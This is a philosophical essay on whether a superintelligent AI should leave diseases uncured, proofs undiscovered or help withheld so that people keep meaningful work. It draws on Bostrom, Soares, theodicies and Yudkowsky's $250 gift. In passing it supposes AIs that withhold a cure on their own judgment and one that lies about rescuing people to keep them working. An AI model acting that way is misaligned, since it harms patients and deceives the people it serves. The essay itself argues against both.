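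An AI could leave a disease uncured without anyone asking it to, but this avoids the problem only as long as people do not know about it or cannot change the AI's mind. A medical researcher who knows that the AI would produce a cure on request is in nearly the same position as the firefighter. Every day that she does not ask, people stay ill partly because of her, and asking is the most helpful thing she could do.

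Whether Udell is also right about discovery depends on what the AI has done. If the AI knows a proof and hides it, a mathematician who looks for the proof is like a child on an Easter egg hunt. The child finds the egg, and may have searched hard for it, but her parents already knew where it was. The mathematician does more than the child, since other people will learn the proof from her. She is just not the first mind to know it, and Lederman's example of the alien suggests that this does not matter much.

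She might mind more about the secrecy, unless she had agreed to it in advance. Bostrom told Bi that ignorance might become a scarce commodity for people with very long lives, who might want to save some mysteries for later, like the last few bottles of a champagne vintage. They would be asking the AI to keep quiet, as people now ask friends not to reveal the end of a film. This would harm nobody if the mystery were about, say, the early universe, but if the AI hid a cure for a disease, patients would die whom it could have saved.

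An AI that never looked for the proof would not have to hide anything. Udell would presumably say that the discovery is still not pioneering, because the AI could have made it but stepped aside. But mathematicians already step aside for one another. A supervisor may notice a promising question, suspect she could settle it in a week, and leave it for her student. If the student settles it after a year, the theorem is his. He should perhaps be less proud of it than if the best people in the field had tried and failed, but he did not pretend to discover it.

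An AI would find it hard to avoid discovering a particular proof, since it might come across one while working on something else. It might have to stay out of a whole area of mathematics and give up any medicine or engineering that depended on it. When the problem is a disease, choosing not to look for a cure is hardly better than hiding one, since the AI's deliberate ignorance would be no comfort to a dying patient.

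Finally, the AI might be unable to look. If a problem is too hard for any AI, nobody has left it unsolved on purpose, and solving it is as great a discovery as it ever was. People could also make the AI unable to help in certain places. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended, and Alexander says his sentences about them are the only ones in the book he appreciated without reservation. A climber who fell into a crevasse in such a zone could not call on an AI to rescue her, so if her partner hauled her out, he would have saved her life.

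Neither of them had to be on the mountain, but that is true of climbers today, and nobody thinks a mountain rescue is fake because the climber could have stayed at home. This is a good reply to Udell, because people can really need help even in conditions they chose. Unlike the firefighter, the partner did not endanger anyone without their consent.

The reply works only for people who have agreed. Alexander asks what should happen if the climber changes her mind and shouts for help as she lies dying. If she arranged a safe word beforehand, she could call for an AI, and her partner would no longer be the only one who could save her. Without a safe word, someone has to let her die while she begs for rescue. He also imagines a farming community, like the Amish, where people go hungry if the corn fails. Adults might choose that life, but children born there would not have chosen it.

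The victims of disease or violence also don't choose to suffer so that others can achieve something. Bostrom seems unsympathetic to preserving evils for some higher reason. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) quotes a footnote in which he imagines visitors from an advanced civilization who want to keep Earth's ecosystem in its "natural splendor", including its predators, by which they mean human psychopaths. He is criticizing people who want to preserve nature as it is, but an AI that kept a few tyrants in power so that brave people could overthrow them would be doing the same thing as his visitors.

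### God and the village choir

Many religious people already live with an arrangement like the one that worries Udell. They believe that God could do everything they do, and do it better, but chose to leave them some tasks. They find their lives more meaningful as a result. People who lose their faith often go on finding their lives meaningful, even though believers often expect that life without God would have no meaning. This suggests that we might also get used to living with a godlike AI.

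The comparison shows that people can find meaning in work that someone more powerful has left to them, but not that they would find it in work left by an AI. A doctor may believe that God could cure her patient, but she does not expect him to do it if she goes home early, so the patient still depends on her. An AI would cure the patient if she asked. People who lose their faith are an even less reassuring example. They come to believe that nobody will look after the sick if human beings do not, so they see themselves as more needed than before, whereas AI would make people less needed.

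Religious practice might also change. Alexander suggests that if vastly improved minds worked out which religion was true, and exactly what each act of worship achieved, going to church might feel like filing a tax return. He also wonders what people with no unmet needs would pray for.

Another reply to Udell is that most people do not need to matter to the whole world. Few of us are transforming society now, and a man who runs the village choir may be content to matter to the village. If that is all he wants, a solved world could give him plenty of meaning, though people who want to change the course of history would be unable to do so.

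But the man's importance to the village is partly practical. Somebody has to book the hall, photocopy the music and persuade the tenors to come. An AI could do all of this better, though it could not satisfy the singers' wish to have him in particular. So local importance would survive only where people want a certain person, as the girl wants her father at the concert, and not just the job done.

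### Loving the good without producing it

Perhaps people could have meaningful lives without being useful at all. Bostrom discusses the theory of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. As Hammerton explains it, Metz thinks a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces something of value. If AI can do everything better, people's efforts no longer produce value, and Bostrom accepts that by Metz's standard their lives would lack a crucial ingredient. But he asks why it would not be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around her, of which there would be more than there are now. His own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", does not require a meaningful life to produce anything good.

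A woman who loves animals might move to an island where every animal is healthy and safe. She would be just as good a person as before, and it would be perverse of her to wish that some of the animals were ill. Bostrom is right that she can still be oriented towards the good. But if she had instead spent those years running an animal shelter, she could also look back on dogs that were alive because of her. That seems to be a further good that loving animals alone does not provide, even if she should be glad to do without it.

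Hammerton's main criticism is that Bostrom never weighs such goods against one another. Bostrom suggests that bliss and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, but he doesn't say how much of them it would take, and we need to know this to decide whether the exchange is worth it. The same criticism applies to anyone who wants an AI to hold back but doesn't say how valuable it is for people to be useful. Hammerton adds that Bostrom does not defend his theory of meaning against its rivals.

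Bostrom has indicated that his first priority would be getting rid of the bad things in human and animal lives. He told Clearer Thinking that this might be reason enough to want a solved world, even before we count its pleasures. In a later paper he considers when to develop superintelligence, looking only at what would be best for people alive now. Exame's *Todos morrem mesmo* (2026) reports that he compares developing it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without the operation. If a superintelligence with good aims kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. He calculates that developing it would then raise life expectancy even if there were nearly a 97 per cent chance that it killed everyone, since three per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years, roughly what an average person has left today.

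The paper does not recommend building superintelligence immediately, since waiting might make it safer. Its calculation also leaves out how good those 1,400 years would be, so someone who thinks a life without needed work is barely worth living could reject the conclusion. Bostrom plainly does not hold that view. In a Wired interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, he called himself a "fretful optimist" and said he is excited about radically improving human life.

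### Editing out the desire to be needed

He does accept that people would lose something they care about. In a 2026 interview, Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, he says that many people base their self-esteem on supporting a family or being useful to society, and that we could no longer contribute in this way if AI overtook us in every field. In a plastic utopia, though, a nurse who was miserable because nobody needed her could ask an AI to remove her desire to be needed.

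Whether this would solve her problem depends on why being needed is good. If it is good for her only because she wants it, she loses nothing once she stops wanting it, just as someone who stops craving cigarettes loses nothing by going without them. If it is good for her whether or not she wants it, she would still lack it and would only stop noticing. A drug could spare a father grief over his son's death by making him forget he had ever loved the boy, but most fathers would refuse to take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it matters whether people still have a part of their own to play among far more capable minds.

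The comparison with grief is somewhat unfair, because the remedy seems more like getting over a disappointment than like forgetting a child. The father's love is a response to his son, who deserved it, whereas the nurse wants there to be people who need her, and it would be better if there were none. She could give up only the wish to be the one who helped, and still care about the sick and be delighted that they had all recovered.

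The desire to be useful might also fade without anybody editing it. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom asks how people with Bostrom's own values would want to live in a solved world, when its inhabitants would probably have very different values. People in other times and places would have asked about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. If Hanson is right, the wish to be useful may eventually seem as dated as the wish to die gloriously in battle. But an AI has to deal first with the people who already exist, and many of them want to be needed.

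For those people, an AI would have to choose between changing the desire, leaving it unsatisfied and leaving problems in place to satisfy it. It should not change anyone's desires without permission. But suppose the AI offers to change the nurse's desire, and the only alternative is to leave some patients uncured so that she can look after them. She may give up something valuable if she accepts, but if she refuses, those patients stay ill for her sake, and unlike the climbers in the crevasse zone, they never agreed to it.

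## A disease left uncured for people to cure

A scientist who cured cancer would have one of the greatest achievements in history. The work is difficult, it has occupied gifted people for generations, and its result would matter enormously to others, so it meets all of Bradford and Hurka's criteria. Suppose an AI could produce a cure for every form of cancer today, while researchers working without it would need ten more years. If the AI waits so that the researchers can have their achievement, people will die during those ten years of cancers it could have cured.

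### Obstacles worth keeping

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, often tells people that problems like global warming would be easier to fix with "superintelligent friends", and they often reply that a life without problems would be terrible. In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* (2023), he agrees completely. He thinks an AI could ruin the future by solving everyone's problems and giving people whatever they ask for. He guesses that a good future would leave people with obstacles and decisions that have real consequences, including the chance to make a mess of things.

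He also guesses that it would end senseless death and prevent brief lapses of judgment from causing horrific, irreversible harm. So he wants consequences to stay roughly in proportion to mistakes. A woman who opens a restaurant on the wrong street might still lose her savings, but a driver would not lose his daughter because he glanced at his phone for two seconds.

On Soares's view, an AI should cure most cancer, because often nobody did anything to bring it on, and even when somebody did, the penalty is far too harsh. According to IARC's *Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026), a summary from the cancer research agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), lung cancer killed about 1.9 million people in 2024, and tobacco is among the main avoidable risks. Someone who took up smoking at fifteen made a bad decision, but he does not deserve to die of it at sixty. On this view, an AI should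 cure him too, though it might let him struggle to give up cigarettes.

Soares offers no rule for telling a worthwhile obstacle from a senseless harm. He thinks philosophers have not yet worked out what is good, so giving an AI their current list would be a mistake. He hopes that people will eventually build AIs that care about the same things we do. He would not attempt this with the first powerful AIs, which he thinks should do only the minimum needed to end the period of greatest danger.

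One reader who replied to him proposes that an AI should solve the problems that need solving, or at least the important ones, as soon as possible, and leave people the challenges they choose. The reader grants that medical researchers probably enjoy being part of the fight against cancer, but says that if a button would eliminate cancer forever, "no sane person would refuse to" push it.

The same reader also questions the rule, because a theoretical problem can be much more absorbing and ultimately more rewarding when civilization depends on it than when it is a trivial puzzle. If so, the problems an AI left to people might lose much of their appeal once it had solved the others. The reader wonders if people could work in immersive simulations of the search for a cancer cure, or in enormous escape rooms.

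A simulated laboratory could be as difficult as a real one, but it would not bring back what the reader fears losing. If the researcher knows the patients are simulated, she knows that nothing depends on her. If she doesn't know, she is much like someone in Nozick's experience machine.

The doubt is therefore a good one, but it gives an AI little reason to leave cancer for people to cure. The work is so absorbing because people will die without it, which is also why it is so bad to wait.

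### A hundred lives each

IARC estimates that 9.8 million people died of cancer in 2024. At that rate, about a hundred million people would die during a ten-year delay in curing it. If a million researchers worked on the disease throughout those years and all shared in the success, there would be a hundred deaths for each researcher, so each one's achievement would have to be good enough to outweigh a hundred lives.

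This probably makes waiting look better than it is. UICC's *IARC releases GLOBOCAN 2024* (2026) reports a projection that cancer deaths will reach 17.5 million a year by 2050. If deaths rise steadily to that figure, a ten-year delay starting in 2027 would result in about 120 million deaths. This estimate also leaves out grief and survivors' illness, and it assumes that the researchers succeed on time.

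Even if a cure gave cancer patients only ten more years on average, because many are old and would soon have died of something else, the delay would still mean a thousand years of life lost for each researcher. Recruiting more researchers would not help much either. To reduce the toll to one death per researcher, a hundred million people would have to work on cancer, which is more than the population of Germany.

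Perhaps the achievement would belong to everyone, since people who have never seen a laboratory might be proud that humans had cured cancer. But there are about eight billion people, so the delay would lead to one death for every eighty of them. It would be appalling for eighty neighbours to let a woman on their street die so that they could all feel proud when human doctors later found a cure.

These comparisons also overstate what the researchers stand to lose. If the AI cured cancer, they could spend the next ten years on other difficult work, and if effort and competence are all that make achievement valuable, they might lose almost nothing. So only the extra value of curing cancer themselves, over whatever they would have done instead, has to be weighed against the hundred lives.

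Some philosophers don't think we should add up benefits and harms to different people in this way. They would rather compare people one at a time and ask who has the strongest complaint. They should still reach the same conclusion, because a woman of forty who dies of leukaemia loses about half her life, and no researcher loses nearly as much by being too late to find the cure.

The researchers' claim is more sympathetic when the delay is shorter. Imagine a team that has worked on a cure for thirty years and will finish tomorrow. Beating them by a day would be cruel, and if they were working on a problem in pure mathematics, an AI should certainly wait. But WHO (2026) puts deaths from cancer at more than 26,000 a day. If waiting delayed the whole distribution of the cure by a day, roughly that many people would die so that the team could be first. The AI would do better to release the cure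 today and tell everyone how close the team had come.

### From cancer to a jar lid

If an AI left only the rare diseases for people to cure, fewer patients would die, but fewer people would have the achievement of curing them. If a disease kills a hundred people a year and only ten researchers work on it, a ten-year delay in curing it results in a thousand deaths, which is again a hundred for each researcher.

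The answer is less obvious when nobody dies. Suppose a hundred million people have mild hay fever, and a thousand researchers could cure it in ten years. Waiting for them would mean a billion more seasons of hay fever, or a million for each researcher. If we add up the harms, the AI should probably still provide the cure at once. But if we compare people one at a time, a researcher who loses her life's work has a stronger complaint than anyone who has mild hay fever for another ten years. Holding back therefore begins to look plausible in a case this mild, but only to people who think that many small harms cannot add up to outweigh one large loss.

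Everyone could accept an AI holding back in a more trivial case. An engineer has spent two years designing a jar lid that opens easily, and she will finish in six months. An AI could design one now, but the only harm in waiting is that people will struggle with jars for a while longer. Anyone with arthritis can ask the AI to open the jar. It seems fine for the AI to leave the design to her, and rather unkind for it to finish first.

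But a better jar lid is only a small achievement. Not much depends on it, so the engineer's work is already close to a puzzle she set herself. In these examples, the harm of waiting becomes acceptable only when the problem lacks most of the importance that was supposed to make solving it better than playing a game.

People could keep important work, because the expected harm from leaving them a problem depends on how much worse they would do than the AI, and not directly on how serious the problem is. Suppose an AI could certainly save a patient but leaves her to a doctor who has a 99 per cent chance of saving her, and will not step in if he fails. Let the patient's life be worth 1 and let *k* be what saving her would add to the doctor's own life. The expected gain is 0.99*k* and the expected loss is 0.01, so leaving her to him does more good than harm if *k* is greater than one ninety-ninth,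 which is not absurdly high. If he had only an even chance, *k* would have to be greater than 1, so saving her would have to be worth more to him than her life is to her.

So an AI might leave people serious work that they do almost as well as it could. For example, it might let a midwife deliver a healthy baby if the mother prefers that and accepts the small extra risk. Curing cancer is different because, in the example, people are ten years behind the AI. If AIs keep improving faster than people, there will be less and less work that people can do almost as well.

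An AI could also provide a drug and leave people to find out why it works. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. He won a Nobel Prize for this research, and patients could take aspirin in the meantime. Cancer researchers could have similar achievements after an AI had cured their patients, as long as the explanation wasn't needed to treat somebody else.

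### What Lederman would grieve for

Even if the AI should obviously cure cancer, the researchers would lose a chance to meet other people's needs, and Lederman counts meeting those needs as good in itself. Karl Marx set out a more ambitious version of this idea in his 1844 notebooks. He thought that we fully realize our nature by producing what others need and so coming to recognize them in ourselves, which would mean that people whom nobody needed could never fully realize theirs.

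Lederman is drawn to this idea but has come to see it as "misplaced machismo". He and Marx both grew up in cultures that admired work, and he thinks they shouldn't confuse their upbringing with the basic values of human life. This is why he accuses would-be heroes of narcissism.

The charge is fair against a researcher who wishes cancer had lasted longer, but not against one who is delighted that her patients have recovered and also sad that her part in their lives is over. An army surgeon may miss the years when he was most useful and still be horrified by the thought of another war. Bill Gates, as Lederman mentions, has written that he worries what purpose people would have if we solved problems like hunger and disease, but his foundation has kept spending billions of dollars on solving them.

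Lederman himself expects to grieve the end of needed work. He compares it to the disappearance of the dialects in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. Chestnuts were once so important there that one village named a street lined with chestnut trees "bread street", and the dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and chestnut porridge. The young people no longer speak these dialects, and some of them buy their chestnuts in a shop. He thinks it is reasonable to mourn this loss, but even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, to a time when they could not be sure of a meal.

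Lederman thinks a world without needed work could more than make up for the loss, with love and friendship, extraordinary works of art, and journeys to mountains on Mars. This may be true for people in general but not for some of those who lose the most. Lederman admits that he might not be able to adapt, and a sixty-year-old cancer researcher might not find a trip to Mars a good substitute for her work.

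She would care about staying alive, though. IARC says that one man in nine and one woman in thirteen will die of cancer. If half of the million researchers are women, about 94,000 of them would die of it at those rates. The AI's waiting would therefore kill some of the people it was meant to benefit, and many others would lose a husband or a parent. If the AI cured cancer instead, the researchers would lose the problem, but the cure itself would be the first part of their compensation.

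### Hick, Swinburne and the uses of disease

Many religious people believe that God could cure cancer at any moment, so they have to explain why he doesn't. A theodicy is an attempt to show that a good and all-powerful God could have adequate reasons for allowing evils. Two modern theodicies have nearly the same form as the argument that a powerful AI should hold back. According to both, people would miss something important if God removed every hardship.

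In *Extract 1*, a passage from his book *Philosophy of Religion*, John Hick (1963) asks us to imagine a paradise without pain. A murderer's knife would turn to paper, a robbed bank would find its safe full again, and a climber who fell would float gently to the ground. Nobody would have to work, because idleness could do no harm. There would be no sciences, because the laws of nature would keep changing to protect people. Nobody could be brave or generous. Hick thinks this world might be pleasant but would be the worst possible one for "soul-making", the process by which free people develop good characters by struggling with difficulties.

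An AI that prevented every harm would bring us closer to this paradise, but a cure for cancer alone would not bring us very close. People would still fall off ladders, lose their jobs and quarrel with their families, so they would still have plenty of occasions for courage. Hick does not think we need the particular hardships we have. If our world lacked them, he writes, "it would have to contain others instead". People eradicated smallpox by 1980, and nobody suggests that this has made good character harder to develop.

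Richard Swinburne (1995), in *The Problem of Evil*, argues more directly that God may allow disease. He thinks God may allow an evil for the sake of some good if four conditions hold. God must have no other morally permissible way to bring about the good, even by a miracle, and God must in fact bring it about. God must also have the right to allow the evil, and the harm that will probably result must be less than the good.

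Medical research is one of Swinburne's examples of such a good. People can choose whether to devote their lives to it only if some people are ill. He considers whether God could have given everyone true beliefs about what causes each disease, and left them only the choice of whether to act. He thinks this would take away the chance to use reason on something that matters, and would make moral decisions too easy, since the hardest ones are those in which we are unsure what will happen. An AI that gave people a cure for cancer would be doing much the same as this God, so Swinburne's argument seems to count against handing over the cure.

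Lederman also has some evidence that people need to be useful. Unemployed people in Western Europe usually have enough money to live on, but they often say they feel "on the scrap heap". This supports his claim about the value of service, but it does not show that anyone should keep a disease going so that people can be of service. An unemployed nurse who wants a hospital job would be shocked if somebody offered to start an epidemic to give her one.

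Swinburne expects people to ask why God could not have given us milder evils, such as diseases that never maim or kill, and accidents that disable people for a year or two but not for life. He answers that this would be a "toy-world", where our choices mattered only a little and God kept the real choices for himself. Yet such a world is very close to the future Soares hopes for. Both think people need real consequences, but they disagree about whether those have to include death and ruin.

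Soares seems to have the stronger argument. Parents in rich countries today still find that their decisions matter, even though a feverish child nearly always recovers. Those decisions can still affect whether a child grows up kind or cruel, and whether that child still speaks to them at forty. Parents two centuries ago, most of whom could expect to bury at least one child, might have thought that today's parents live in a toy-world.

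Swinburne compares God to a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one. If the father watches every move and steps in the moment the elder son does something wrong, he has not really shared the job. That is a good reason not to intervene at every mistake, but a sensible father can let his elder son decide about games and bedtime and still pull the younger boy off a railway line. Doing so saves the younger boy's life and only slightly reduces the elder son's responsibility.

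### Using another person's pain

One objection to Hick is that suffering often does not improve people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* notes that some people become more generous or patient when they suffer, while others become angry or despondent. Hick replies that God offers an opportunity to grow and does not guarantee that we will take it. This reply is reasonable when an adult becomes bitter after losing his job, but it fails when a baby dies of cancer, because she had no opportunity to grow. In *God and the Problem of Evil*, Brian Earp accepts that soul-making could explain why some evil exists, but he argues that it cannot justify the kinds or amount of evil we see.

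A defender of holding back can avoid part of this objection, because he claims only that curing cancer would be good for the researchers, not that cancer is good for the patients. But he then faces a worse objection, that one person suffers so that someone else can benefit.

Swinburne tries to answer the objection by arguing that the sufferer benefits too. He thinks being of use to others is an enormous good, even if we don't choose it and never find out. Suppose that before you were born, you had to choose between two lives lasting a few minutes each. In one you would feel intense pleasure, like that of heroin, with no effect on anybody else. In the other you would feel pain like that of childbirth, which would do other people good for years. Swinburne thinks the painful life would be better for you.

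He may be right about those two lives, but if an AI can cure a cancer patient, she can get well and then be useful in some less painful way. Simpson (2008), in *Avoiding the Afterlife*, also objects that Swinburne's argument fails to distinguish the different ways people can be useful. A researcher is useful because of what she does, while a patient may be useful only because of what happens to her. Swinburne himself concedes that it is less good to be useful in the second way, and it would be hard to persuade a patient that giving others a problem to solve was his share of the benefit.

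In *Theodicy*, Nick Trakakis (2008) argues that arguments like Swinburne's make the world worse. Drawing on the philosopher D. Z. Phillips, he claims that people who accept the soul-making theodicy tend to see others' suffering as an opportunity for themselves. He adds that in such theories God treats people merely as means, which Immanuel Kant thought nobody should do. Trakakis also discusses Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who collects stories of tortured children, some of which Dostoevsky took from newspapers. Ivan says he is returning his ticket because he refuses any final harmony that depends on the children's suffering.

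Swinburne takes this kind of criticism seriously. In a passage Trakakis quotes, he says that when he sees the world's horrors on television he asks himself, "Do I really mean this?", and always concludes that he does.

The complaint about using people applies to only some of the AIs that leave cancer uncured. An AI that leaves cancer patients ill so that researchers will have something important to do is using them, because its plan would not work if the patients were well. An AI that has no time for cancer because it is busy curing malaria is not using them. The complaint is still serious when there are only a few patients, so it does not depend on the figure of a hundred lives.

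### An AI that inherits cancer

An AI might seem to need less of an excuse than God for leaving cancer uncured, because it would not have created the disease, and harming someone is usually worse than failing to help her. A man who walks past a drowning child has done less wrong than whoever pushed her in. But if he could easily have saved her, he has still done something terrible, even if he left her so that a trainee lifeguard could gain experience.

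An AI would also lack several of the reasons that Hick and Swinburne attribute to God. Hick's God has to decide what kind of world to make, and if he prevented every harm by miracles, there would be no stable laws for people to learn. An AI could cure cancer with drugs, which would leave those laws intact. It would also arrive in a world where people were already trying to end the disease, and withholding a cure from them would be an odd way to respect their efforts.

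God may also have a right that an AI lacks. Swinburne says that a parent may take her child to the dentist and let him suffer for his own good, but a stranger may not do this without the parents' permission. He thinks parents may even let one child suffer somewhat for the good of another, because they are the source of so much that is good in the child's life. He thinks God has far greater rights for the same reason. *God's less social side*, a review of Swinburne in Times Higher Education, complains that this right is very limited for human carers but turns out to be virtually unlimited for God.

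An AI that had fed and housed everyone for a century might claim to be a benefactor of this kind. But parents lose most of these rights when their children grow up, however generous they were. A forty-year-old woman can refuse to go to the dentist, and her mother certainly can't withhold medicine from her so that her brother can learn to be a doctor.

An AI also could not claim that it had no chance to ask patients whether they wanted the cure. *Swinburne’s response to the problem of evil*, a set of lecture notes, compares God with an evil doctor who makes one person suffer for another's benefit. It lists two differences that might excuse God: his authority, and the fact that he could not ask us before we existed what sort of world we would choose. Cancer patients already exist, and an AI could ask each of them. Nearly all would want the cure. If a few said no, researchers could try to save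 them, but those patients would be ill only because they had agreed to stay ill, which again raises Udell's difficulty about dangers left in place on purpose.

Finally, Hick and Swinburne both rely on life after death. Swinburne says that if someone's life on Earth is bad on balance, God has a duty to make up for it afterwards. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* (1966), Hick rejects compensation in proportion to suffering, but he thinks everyone will eventually share in an endless good that makes all their suffering worthwhile. Without this, he says, some lives would be wasted, and God would be either not perfectly loving or not all-powerful. An AI can do nothing for a woman it lets die in the third year of its ten-year wait, though it can later give the cure to her children.

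## The 250-dollar gift: when help makes effort irrelevant

An AI that had cured cancer would still have to decide how much to help people with other things, such as their careers and savings. Fewer lives are at stake there, so it could give more weight to what people could achieve for themselves. But giving people less help does not always leave them more to achieve.

*Free to Optimize*, a 2009 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a gift of $250. A powerful AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It knows you so well that it can predict you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone, so it gives you $250 and goes away. You then earn the $999,750, as you would have done anyway.

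You could say that you made 99.975 per cent of the money yourself. Yudkowsky is more drawn to the answer that your work made no difference to your wealth, because if you had been going to do nothing all day, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole million.

### Three policies

Let *e* be the amount you earn, in dollars. If the AI makes up any shortfall below a million, your final wealth is the larger of *e* and 1,000,000. If it gives you a million whatever you earn, your final wealth is 1,000,000 + *e*. If it matches your earnings dollar for dollar, your final wealth is 2*e*.

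| You earn | Top-up to $1,000,000 | Flat gift of $1,000,000 | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,500 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 | $2,400,000 |

Under the top-up, an extra dollar of earnings adds nothing to your wealth until you pass a million, because the AI gives you a dollar less. The flat gift is four thousand times as large as the $250, but with it an extra dollar of earnings still adds a full dollar. With matching, it adds two. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI that gave you more also "constrained your destiny less".

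Your work makes the most difference under matching, but matching gives nothing to someone who can't work. As a compromise, the AI could make up half of any shortfall. Someone who earned nothing would then get $500,000, and each dollar they earned below the target would still add fifty cents to their total. Governments face the same choice when they decide how quickly to withdraw benefits as people's wages rise.

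Matching can also be very cheap. If the AI added 25 cents to every thousand dollars you earned, you would receive almost exactly $250 and finish with almost exactly a million. You would do the same work and get the same money as in Yudkowsky's example. The two AIs would differ only in what they would have done if you had earned less.

### Before and after the forecast

The AI pays you before you start work, which makes the case harder to judge. Suppose it forecasts that you will earn *f* dollars, and you actually earn *e*. If *f* is below a million, the AI gives you 1,000,000 − *f*, so you end up with *e* + 1,000,000 − *f*. If we hold the forecast fixed at $999,750, your total is *e* + 250, and every dollar you earn adds to it. But if the AI is never wrong, *f* equals *e* whatever you decide, and the total is always a million.

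People who disagree about this tend to disagree in the same way about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor shows you two boxes, an open one containing $1,000 and a closed one. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. Some people take both boxes because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one. Yudkowsky takes only the closed box because people who do that end up rich, and he reasons the same way about the $250. Someone who takes both boxes will reply that once you have the $250, you will get nothing more unless you work.

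But we can see what is wrong with the top-up without solving Newcomb's problem. Suppose the AI waits until the end of the year and then makes up the difference. It no longer needs a forecast, and people on both sides of Newcomb's problem should agree that if you earned less than the target, your work did not affect how much money you ended up with.

### Does the small gift interfere less?

One reader of *Free to Optimize* proposes measuring the AI's help by how much you would have made without it. By that test, the AI gave you $250 in one case and a million dollars in the other, so the small gift interfered less. This is a sensible measure of what the AI did for you, but to measure how much your own work mattered, we have to compare what happens if you work with what happens if you don't. In Dietz's story, the temple would not depend on Sisyphus even if Heracles stood beside him all day without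 touching the boulder.

Another reader points out that your choices still determine whether you earned a fortune or were idle and received one. This is right, and on Bradford's account of achievement it may be all that matters. If you spent the year building up a bakery, the difficulty and the skill were real whatever the AI would have done about your bank balance. If you cared about the bread and not the money, you lose hardly anything to the top-up. You lose much more if the AI guarantees the result you are trying to achieve, for example by deciding that your novel should have ten thousand readers and recruiting however many you fail to attract.

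Yudkowsky himself raises a more worrying objection. Suppose the AI gives you a flat million dollars because it wants you to have exactly $1,999,750 and has calculated that this gift will get you there. This is another top-up with a higher target. So whether you can be happy about a gift seems to depend on why the AI gave it, even if the money is the same. That would make it hard for an AI to know how to help anyone. It also seems an odd view for someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because he cares only about what works.

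He replies that we sometimes care only about getting a result, and sometimes also care how we get it. If he were trying to cure cancer, he would not mind if an AI did it instead. But he does care whether his own life goes well because of what he does. He adds that an AI's way of deciding usually shows in what it does, since an AI that was not aiming at exactly a million would be unlikely to have given exactly $250.

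A reader improves on this reply by suggesting that what matters is how the AI would have acted if you had worked more or less hard, so we don't need to know anything about its thoughts. People care about this in ordinary life too. A woman who did well at an interview for a job in her father's firm may reasonably be upset to learn that he would have hired her anyway, because it means her performance made no difference.

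### Heirs and bankers

Her father can guarantee her a job, but he cannot foresee her whole career, so she still has plenty to do for herself. Yudkowsky thinks that human helpers nearly always leave us room for our own effort. A far more intelligent helper might leave none, and our choices could then stop affecting what happens to us.

He also warns that people may stop trying if they believe help is completely reliable. His example is a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. She could still do things, but she doesn't need to, and her remaining motives may be too weak to get her started. He admits that not every such child turns out this way. Trials of AI tutors provide more direct evidence than this example does.

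An AI can avoid one of these dangers and still cause the other. A flat gift of a million dollars preserves the link between work and wealth, but you may stop working because you will probably care less about the next dollar once you are rich. A secret top-up breaks that link, but you will work as hard as ever because you don't know about it.

So an AI that only wanted people to keep trying might lie, claiming it would let them fail and then rescuing them when they did. Yudkowsky remarks that this trick "didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke", who ran the US central bank in the years around the 2008 financial crisis. He presumably means that bankers expected a rescue whatever officials told them, and so took more risks.

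A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but Yudkowsky thinks it shouldn't. He wants to actually steer his own life, not just believe that he does. Similarly, someone in love wants a partner with feelings, not a puppet that seems to have them. The philosopher Toby Ord asked him whether two people with exactly the same brain states could then have different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said yes, because by "fun" he means what makes a life worth living, not a kind of experience. Ord replied that this was a strange thing to call fun, which is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's choice of word but not to his view.

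Even a perfect lie would only keep people working, without making their work matter. Yudkowsky also considers changing people so that they don't relax when they expect help, but he prefers to look first for changes to their surroundings. An AI could avoid both lying to people and changing their minds by promising less and keeping its word. For example, it might announce that it will never let anyone starve but will not save a failing bakery.

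### Rules in place of favours

Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should give people a world with better rules and then leave them to live in it. The rules would have to be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use. His model is gravity. People know that it works the same way for everyone, so engineers learned how it works and built aeroplanes rather than praying for an exception. He expects that if an AI granted individual requests, people would treat it as a god and pray to it.

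Yudkowsky got the idea from the law. In many countries, judges follow earlier decisions even when they think they could now do better. The usual justification is that people can make contracts and plans only if they know what the courts will do, and one reader told him that the economist Friedrich Hayek had made much the same argument. On this view, the law does not have to make the world perfect, because its purpose is to let people improve their own lives. Before he learned this justification, Yudkowsky assumed that judges were merely respecting the past. He thought an engineer who had to follow every past engineer's decisions would build bad bridges, and he disliked such deference because his Orthodox Jewish school had taught him that medieval rabbis would always be wiser than modern ones.

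But a rule can be stable, simple and the same for everyone and still make effort irrelevant, as the top-up would if it gave everyone with less than a million dollars the difference. So Yudkowsky needs to add that what people get under the rules should depend on what they do. Two of his readers suggest real policies that fit his proposal to different degrees. One would rather have a fixed unemployment benefit than have an official decide whether more money would make him lazy. Another proposes an unconditional income for everybody, which is a smaller version of the flat gift. The unconditional income preserves more of the reward for working, since an unemployment benefit usually stops when someone finds a job.

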